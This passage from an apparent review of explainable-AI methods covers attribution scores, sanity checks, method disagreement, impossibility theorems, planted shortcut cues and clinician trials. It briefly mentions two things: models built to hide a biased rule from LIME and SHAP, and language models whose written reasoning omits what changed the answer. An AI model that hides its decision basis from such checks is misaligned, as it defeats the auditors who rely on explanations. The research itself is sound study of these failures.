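The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. F(S) is the expected output given only the features in S, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly those features come before i. Lundberg and Lee showed that only these scores satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure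 computes Shapley values if it weights the altered copies in a particular way.

A network cannot run with a pixel missing, so SHAP has to fill in the features it leaves out. Lundberg and Lee average the network's output over the values the missing features are likely to take given the known ones. This average is hard to estimate, so most software draws the missing values from other cases, ignoring the known ones. This can produce combinations unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the network's response to them distorts the scores.

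Sundararajan and colleagues show with a small example that the two methods can disagree even when both work as designed. A model outputs the smaller of two readings, min(x₁, x₂). Both readings are 0 at the baseline, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The output rises from 0 to 1, so each method has one point to divide between the readings.

On the straight path from the baseline to the input, x₂ is always three times x₁, so x₁ is always the smaller reading and the output depends only on x₁. The average gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 to x₁ and (3 − 0) × 0 = 0 to x₂.

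Using the same baseline, SHAP switches the readings on one at a time. The output stays at 0 until both are on, so whichever reading comes second gets credit for the whole increase.

| Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. The right choice depends on what the user wants to know. Lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 does not change the output, which fits x₂'s score of 0 under Integrated Gradients. Setting x₂ to 0 reduces the output to 0, which fits better with SHAP's score of 0.5. A doctor who sees only the scores cannot tell which kind of change they describe.

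The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the choices behind such scores, including what the absence of a feature means, which baseline the input is compared with, and which path connects the two. Two people can apply the same method to the same model and get different scores because they picked different baselines.

### Concepts and training examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which measures the effect of a concept, such as stripes, on a network's output for a whole class of pictures, such as zebras. Scores for single pixels do not show whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras in general. To use TCAV, the user collects pictures of striped things (a few dozen can be enough) and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and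 records the activity in one layer. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activity. The direction c, at right angles to that boundary, represents "more striped".

For each zebra picture, TCAV calculates how the zebra score h would change if the layer's activity a moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = ∇h(a) · c

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this value is positive. A score of 0.9 means a small push towards stripes would raise the zebra score for 90% of the pictures. The TCAV score does not depend on the size of the rise, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture would score 1.

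Any collection of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. People can use TCAV to test a cue without editing any images, but only if they already suspect that cue.

Other methods rank the training examples by their influence on an output. An example's influence is how much the model's loss on the case in question would change if that example were left out of training. Retraining a large network once per example would take far too much computation, so methods such as the one Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang published in 2017 estimate the change from gradients. If the most influential examples behind a pneumonia warning all came from one hospital, a developer would have a reason to look for a hospital cue, but the ranking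 would not show which feature of those images the network had used.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map meant to explain a network's output should change if the network loses everything it learned in training. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on several networks, including Inception v3, a large photograph classifier. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heat maps.

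| Method | Effect of random weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Pass |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM | Almost no change | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Positive and negative scores scrambled, but the map looks similar | Mixed |

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps still showed the shape of a bird after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the maps retain features of the image itself. When the scores were compared with their plus and minus signs included, the maps from before and after randomization were almost uncorrelated. A person looking at the maps could easily miss this change, especially if the software displays only the size of each score.

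In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores across most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input for legitimate ones.

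An edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model, produced output strikingly similar to some of the heat maps when given the same pictures. A heat map that traces the outline of a lung may therefore look convincing only because the lung has edges.

Later studies qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. It tested networks trained to classify constructed pictures by only one of the objects in them. Guided Backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. It highlighted the object that determined the label, and its map for the trained network differed visibly from its map for a random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the weight test with eight methods. It found that all those that leave the gradients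 unmodified responded to the test, as did DeepLift, which compares the input with a reference, and DeepLift's SHAP version.

So a method that fails the check on one kind of picture may pass on another, and a developer would have to run the check on the network and images in question. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it is faithful, because there is normally no correct map to compare it with. Experiments with a planted cue avoid this problem.

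### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same output. By disagreement, they mostly meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the answer. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

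Krishna and colleagues then measured how much LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods disagreed on two tables of data about people, a set of news texts and a set of photographs. One table described criminal defendants by seven features, and the model predicted which were at high risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features ran in opposite directions for some defendants. On the news texts, most pairs ranked fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position.

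Some of this disagreement follows from what the methods compute. On the tables, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the plain gradient disagreed with Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad depend only on the effect of small changes around the input, while gradient × input also multiplies by the feature's value and Integrated Gradients by its distance from a baseline. Agreement also depends on whether the methods rank patches or single pixels. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked single pixels with a correlation of only 0.001.

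This helps explain the disagreement, but it doesn't help users decide which method to trust. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of explanations for the same prediction. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose SHAP most often when methods disagreed, but that isn't evidence that its explanations are faithful.

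*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This would spare users from choosing between conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is weaker evidence for an explanation than an edit that changes the output as the explanation predicted.

Even a single method can rank features differently after the developer retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a lending model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability. The paper also proves that when features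 are correlated, no ranking can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order all at once.

Caraker and colleagues stress that this is not an error in SHAP, because the retrained models do rely on different features, as one would expect from underspecification. They propose averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. The average is stable, but it describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so a hospital can't use it to learn which features the particular model it bought relies on.

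All these disagreements arise between people using the methods in good faith. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can also deliberately build a model that follows a biased rule while LIME and SHAP produce explanations that hide it.

### A limit on attribution scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proved that two inferences users often draw from feature scores are unreliable for any method that is both complete and linear. One is that a score of zero means the output does not depend on the feature. The other is that a positive score means raising the feature would raise the output. Here, a method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of single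 features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP have both properties.

The simplest case has one feature, x, which is the brightness of a mark on an X-ray, from 0 (no mark) to 1 (full brightness). The baseline is 0. Model A always outputs 0. Model B's output rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Model C's output starts at 1, falls to 0 at x = 0.5, and stays there. The table shows the models' outputs and the score the mark gets at full brightness.

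| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Score at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When there is only one feature, a complete method must give it a score equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This score is 0 − 0 = 0 for both A and B, but they respond differently if the mark fades slightly to 0.9. A stays at 0, while B rises to 0.2. C responds to the slightly fainter mark exactly as A does, but its score is −1.

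The scores are correct as comparisons with an image that has no mark, but they fail as a guide to small changes because they also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same idea in the full proof. For any behaviour near the input and any score, they construct a model that has both by changing the function elsewhere to produce the required score. Linearity allows them to do this for each feature separately.

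The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the region of interest. A black image usually meets the baseline requirement, as does a set of training images if at least one differs enough. The proof also assumes that the model could be any function in a rich class, including ones that behave as specified near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

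"No better than guessing" also has an exact meaning here. Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides whether a model responds to a feature. The user's sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and the specificity is the chance of clearing a model that does not respond. Each figure is for the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

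Tossing a coin gives a sum of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "yes" gives 1 + 0 = 1. No rule based only on the scores can guarantee a higher sum.

This result covers the worst case, so it does not show that the scores mislead about most models in use. The scores may be informative if the model is linear or the user has other reliable knowledge about it. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages and found that, for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, a complete and linear method gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

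They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if changing that feature would make the output vary more than changing 80% of the other features would. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image test was severe because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually read heat maps by region. Still, these were ordinary trained networks, so the problem is not confined to models built to make explanation methods fail.

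Plain gradients fall outside the theorem because they are not complete. At x = 1, just below full brightness, the slope is 0 for model A and −2 for model B, so the gradient distinguishes the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient always gives the right answer for a small enough change, but it can fail for larger changes, for example when a function has flattened out.

### Querying the model

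Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on altered inputs to find out. They worked out how many runs this takes for a user who wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature varies over a range δ. The test picks random values in that range and raises an alarm if the output ever changes by more than ε. It never flags a model that truly ignores the feature. After n runs, its chance of catching a model that does respond is at least

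1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. Five runs catch at least 92% of such models if L is 1, the feature varies by 5%, and a 1% change in the output matters. If L is 10, the same test needs 57 runs to catch 90%, because the output may respond only in a narrow part of the range.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing a watermark of ten pixels would take roughly 20,000 runs. A computer can manage that, but it can't test every combination of pixels in a whole X-ray. The user therefore has to suspect a particular feature before testing it, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers between two X-rays.

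*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem's negative result to gradients, and here too it is important to know how fast the output can change. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows the range of models that could have produced the output, measured by how well the remaining models could fit random labels. If a nearly straight line is covered in tiny, steep ripples, for example, the gradient at one point depends on the ripple there and reveals nothing about the line as a whole.

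Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are not informative if the model could be any smooth function. They also proved that SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Both methods become informative under stricter conditions, such as a guarantee that the model's output changes slowly and smoothly, or that the tree has few levels. Alternatively, a developer can check that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input and report that along with the explanation.

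This is consistent with the finding that gradients work for tiny changes. Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation shows about the model's behaviour in general, and a developer needs to know less than that to decide whether a slightly fainter mark would change one diagnosis. But their result means that a gradient map for one patient is weak evidence about how the model will diagnose the next.

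### Scoring groups of features

Single-feature scores also can't always capture the effect of features that act together. In the model that outputs the smaller of two readings, x₁ alone produces 0, x₂ alone produces 0, and both together produce 1. No pair of separate scores can match all three outputs, because each score would have to be 0 and the two would have to add up to 1. SHAP's scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total error of 1 across the three cases. Integrated Gradients' scores of 1 and 0 have the same total error, and no pair of scores does better. A single score of 1 for the two readings as a group has no error.

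*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for networks with built-in explanations that add up contributions from parts of the input. If each part is a single feature, the error for some simple functions cannot fall below a certain level, and in the paper's calculations this minimum grew exponentially with the number of features. If the parts are the right groups of features, the error can be zero for any polynomial (a sum of terms that each multiply some features together), and the network needs at most one group per term.

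You and colleagues also built a system that learns the groups. It selects several groups of patches from a picture, each covering a fifth of the picture, runs an existing trained network on each group, and adds up the weighted results. They report better performance than earlier networks of this type on pictures and text. The explanation is faithful by design in one respect, because the weighted results add up to the prediction.

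This does not make post-hoc explanations reliable, because the developer has to rebuild the model to get the group scores, and the proof concerns a different kind of error from the one in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The network that scores each group is also still opaque. If a group contained both a patch of lung and the hospital's marker, it would get a single score, and the user could not tell which had produced it.

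## Do explanations help people notice that a model is wrong?

Explanations sometimes help people notice that a model is wrong. In experiments, they helped when the spurious cue the model relied on was easy to see and people knew, or could guess, what to look for. They helped much less when the cue was unknown or hard to see, and some heat maps made models that worked properly look faulty. In a trial with 457 clinicians, explanations did not make up for the harm done by a deliberately biased model.

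### The husky and the wolf

The best-known evidence that explanations help comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled 60 more photographs, predicting "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

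The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight answers were right, and the two wrong ones were for photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again.

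| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The LIME paper states that the researchers made the classifier bad intentionally, to see whether people would detect the fault. The study is therefore evidence about how people use explanations, but it does not show that normally trained classifiers make this mistake. People often retell the story as an accident. For example, an article from UCI (the University of California, Irvine) about a talk by Sameer Singh, one of LIME's inventors, describes a "seemingly accurate classifier" built by a student, which turned out to recognise only snow.

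This study is encouraging but limited evidence that explanations help people notice a model is wrong. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking again. Almost half had already suspected the snow before seeing the explanations, perhaps because both of the model's mistakes pointed to it. Snow is also easy to see and obviously not part of a wolf.

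Ribeiro and colleagues ran another test with a fault that nobody had planted. Their classifier, which sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, relied on words from the message headers. They compared it with a version trained after they had removed many misleading words. The original did better on held-back messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%), so testing only on held-back messages would have led to choosing the wrong classifier. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, usually chose the better one after seeing explanations of both side by side.

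In another experiment, similar recruits marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds totalling less than 11 minutes, the retrained classifier did much better on the web pages. These people succeeded because anyone can tell that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Judging whether a bright patch on a heat map of an X-ray is related to a disease is much harder.

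### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a cue that the user does not already suspect. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of growth, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, they added a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or blurred the background.

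To check that a network relied on the planted cue, they took images without the cue that the network had not assigned to the cue's class, then added the cue. The share that switched to that class was the network's spurious score. They called a network faulty if its score was above 85%, and sound if its score was below 10% for every cue and class.

They then compared the explanations of faulty and sound networks using three measures. For heat maps, each measure is the visual similarity of two maps. A similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high.

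- The detection measure compares a faulty network's map of an image that contains the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a faulty and a sound network for an image without the cue. A high score is bad, because the faulty network's map looks normal and gives the user no warning.
- The false alarm measure compares the two networks' maps for an image with the cue. A high score is bad, because the sound network looks as if it also relies on the cue.

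The table shows the results for hand X-rays.

| Method | Detection, tag | Detection, blur | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The heat maps marked the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. They also tended to mark the tag when a sound network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the similarity between the sound networks' maps and the ideal map for a network that relied on the tag was 0.73 to 0.81. Guided Backpropagation was the best method at finding the tag, but it also had the highest false alarm score. Its false alarms fit the 2018 finding that its maps barely change when a network's weights are randomised, because a method that outlines any sharp-edged object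 will mark a tag whether or not the network uses it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. But by their own scale, the scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the faulty and sound networks' maps were only weakly similar. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a developer normally has no sound network to compare with, and a map of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag. To find the cue, the developer has to examine an image that contains it and ask for an explanation of the class associated with the cue. DeGrave and colleagues could find the X-ray markers with heat maps because the markers were in the images they examined.

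TCAV, which measures a network's response to a concept the user chooses, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. It did not raise false alarms about sound networks. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound networks. They also tried a version that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the tested images and did not work for stripes or blur.

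The researchers also ranked training images by their influence on an output. For a test image with the cue, the most influential training images contained the cue more often if the network was faulty, and this held for all three cues. A user would still have to pick such a test image and notice what the training images had in common. One standard quality check measures the share of the most influential images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose when the network relied on the cue, so the check made the faulty networks look better.

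Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
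|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had TCAV and knew about possible cues rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. Explanations made the uninformed participants more cautious. They rated the faulty model 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3.

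Differences of one point may not mean much, since participants who knew about possible cues but saw no explanations rated the faulty model higher than the sound one. Half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. They found that heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the detection measure, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal heat maps. They proposed a different test, in which a second network looks at an explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty or a sound model. The score is the second network's accuracy, so 0.5 means the explanations gave it no useful information.

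For each of three planted cues, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple computer-drawn shapes. A second network learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then judged the explanations of the other 30 of each kind.

| Cue | Heat maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
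| Noise over the whole picture | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The scores were well above chance, even for noise with no particular location. Accuracy with heat maps was 84% to 90% for pictures from the cue's class that did not contain the cue. Explanations can therefore contain traces of a fault when a person would see nothing wrong.

This does not yet help a developer who has one model and no idea what the cue might be. The second network had learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or sound with respect to one cue, so in that sense only the people did not know the cue. The result shows that the information exists and that better tools might extract it.

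One way to find the cues a model relies on is to combine explanations from many cases, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues found the photographer's tag in pictures of horses. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) does this for sound recordings, without anyone having to name a suspected cue beforehand. The method mutes short stretches of a clip to find which ones affect the classifier's answer, and keeps the most important tenth. Six AI models that can process sound describe what remains. A language model then looks for concepts that recur across 30 clips of a class, and the method keeps those supported by at least three of the six models.

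The researchers tested it on five classifiers whose training clips paired each target sound with another, such as applause with laughter. Four had learned to rely on the second sound. The liquid classifier was the worst affected. Its average accuracy on liquid and other clips fell from 85% to 58% when the liquid clips contained no female speech. The method named the cue for three of these four classifiers (laughter, male speech and speaking). For the fourth, which relied on wind to recognise birds, it reported only a "continuous sound". The fifth classifier was trained on clips of dogs with a ticking clock but had not learned to rely on the clock, and the method correctly did not report it, though this is only one test of false alarms. The method also made some odd errors, such as describing applause as an explosion, so a person still has to listen to the clips.

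Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compared image heat maps from three networks: the network under examination, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected cue. They treated a region as suspicious if it was highlighted in the maps of the examined network and the cue network, but not in those of the network trained on balanced data. They then sorted the images into groups with similar patterns.

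In one test, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs, but most training patients with fluid were women and most without it were men. The suspicious regions lay mainly around the breast shadow and below the lungs. Across five datasets, the researchers ranked new images by the error rates of the groups they resembled. The top fifth contained far more than a fifth of the errors, so an auditor could find mistakes faster by checking those images first. But covering the suspicious regions had inconsistent effects on the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. Unlike the audio method, this one works only for cues that someone already suspects and has recorded for the training images.

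### The right region but the wrong feature

A heat map shows where a network responds but not what it responds to there, so a reassuring map is weak evidence. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) showed this with photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, the hollow at the disc's centre. The size of the disc alone does not indicate the disease.

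A SHAP heat map marked the optic disc as important to a network trained to detect glaucoma, as a doctor would hope. But the researchers found that such networks can use the size of the disc. They trained networks on images cropped to the outline of the disc, then slightly enlarged the visible area in the test images, but only for patients with glaucoma. The AUC rose to 1.0 because the networks treated a larger area as a sign of disease. The network in the heat map had trained on different images, so this does not prove that it used size too. But a heat map would look the same whether the network used the size of the disc or the proportions of the cup inside it.

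The same study found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect five conditions, using 80% of 93,203 images for training and 20% for testing. Networks trained on whole images did better when tested with the lungs removed than with only the lungs. Other networks, trained on images with a large box blanked out over the lungs, still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple formula that used the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam.

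Some diseases can be visible outside the lungs, so the researchers also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read images with the lungs removed. The resident found only 2 of 35 cases, which suggests that the networks relied on something doctors do not use.

SHAP only partly helped to identify the cues the network was using. SHAP marked pacemakers in some images that the network labelled as showing an enlarged heart, which a doctor can easily understand because people with heart disease are more likely to have a pacemaker. In images without lungs, it marked areas near the edges for no apparent reason. The researchers also point out that SHAP explains one image at a time, so it may miss a cue that covers the whole image, such as a scanner's noise.

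### Clinicians with a biased model

In the studies with planted cues, most of the people judging the model were not experts in the task. Doctors might do better, because they know which parts of an X-ray matter. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. Malcom and Smith describe the results in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw only the predictions. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

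Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points when it gave only predictions, and by 4.4 points when it also showed heat maps. The researchers had deliberately biased other models, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and the explanations did not help them recover the lost accuracy.

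The heat maps in this study correctly showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of old people, so unfaithful explanations can't be the reason for the result, as they could be in some of the other studies. A clinician who sees a heat map over the bones has to work out that the model may be responding to age, and then decide to ignore its advice. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Because the study used written cases, it does not show how clinicians would behave with their own patients. It also does not show how they would behave after training in how such models fail.

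Clinicians might also notice a bad model by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this, but not explanations, in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician decided whether to treat 60 fictional patients and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

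| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for them. Because they followed the labels, they also saw little evidence against them. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients on average, so they saw what happened without the drug in only about three.

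In the second experiment, the physicians thought a useless drug worked for both groups. The AI cannot account for all of that error, because people often credit a treatment when most patients would recover anyway, and no physicians worked without the labels for comparison. The difference between the two ratings is better evidence of the AI's influence. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease and may have assumed somebody had validated the system, so it was not unreasonable to follow it at first.

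Newer research has not produced strong evidence that explanations solve this problem. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In another, researchers randomly assigned each of 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw edited images, which show what would have changed the model's answer, scored higher on understanding and trust than those who saw explanations from LIME or a heat-map method. But the participants were not clinicians, and greater trust is useful only if the model is right.

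Some studies report a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved accuracy, but it included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. The explanations may therefore have helped by persuading people to accept the advice, which would do harm when the model is wrong. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a 2026 review of research on detecting tears in the aorta, found that most models came with some form of explanation, but that no study had tested whether it changed doctors' accuracy or decisions.

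### Should medicine require explanations?

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in The Lancet Digital Health that current explanation methods are a "false hope" for health care. They say these methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, partly because a heat map does not show which features of the marked region influenced the model's output. They recommend thorough internal and external testing instead, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

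Other researchers want such a requirement. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, DeGrave and colleagues, who exposed the faulty COVID-19 detectors, proposed making explainable AI a prerequisite for routine clinical use. *Uncertain-CAM*, another study of COVID-19 detection, argues that any researcher or physician who deploys such a system should understand from its explanations how it reached a conclusion, and that explanations also let researchers check a model for unintended bias. *Developing and Validating Multi-Modal Models for Mortality Prediction in COVID-19 Patients* objects that researchers often use heat maps only as illustrations for publication, a practice it considers not rigorous enough for most clinical uses.

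A good argument for explanations is that they can reveal faults that testing misses. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* discusses a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die and had learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in its training data, but only because patients with asthma had gone to intensive care and received especially aggressive treatment. A hospital that relied on the model might send patients with asthma home. Testing the model at other hospitals could easily miss the problem, because they may treat these patients just as aggressively, so its predictions would be right there too. But a doctor who learned from an explanation that the model counted asthma as a good sign would immediately know that something was wrong.

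The example supports explanations that describe how a model uses a named feature. It gives much less support to heat maps of X-rays, which are less definite. The two sides also have different users in mind. Ghassemi and colleagues consider a doctor deciding about one patient, and Jabbour's trial supports their doubts. DeGrave and colleagues, as researchers, used explanations to find suspicious features across a dataset, then edited images to confirm that the features mattered. A regulator could require developers to do this before release without requiring a heat map for every patient. A rule that only required products to display an explanation would achieve little, since a developer could satisfy it with a Guided Backpropagation map that marks a tag the network ignores.

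## Can language models explain themselves, or be understood from the inside?

Language models can explain themselves only in part. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, but the reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer. Researchers can also study the numbers inside a model, and this has exposed both deliberately planted faults and real ones. But the explanations this produces are incomplete, and simpler methods worked better in several comparisons.

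### Reasoning in writing

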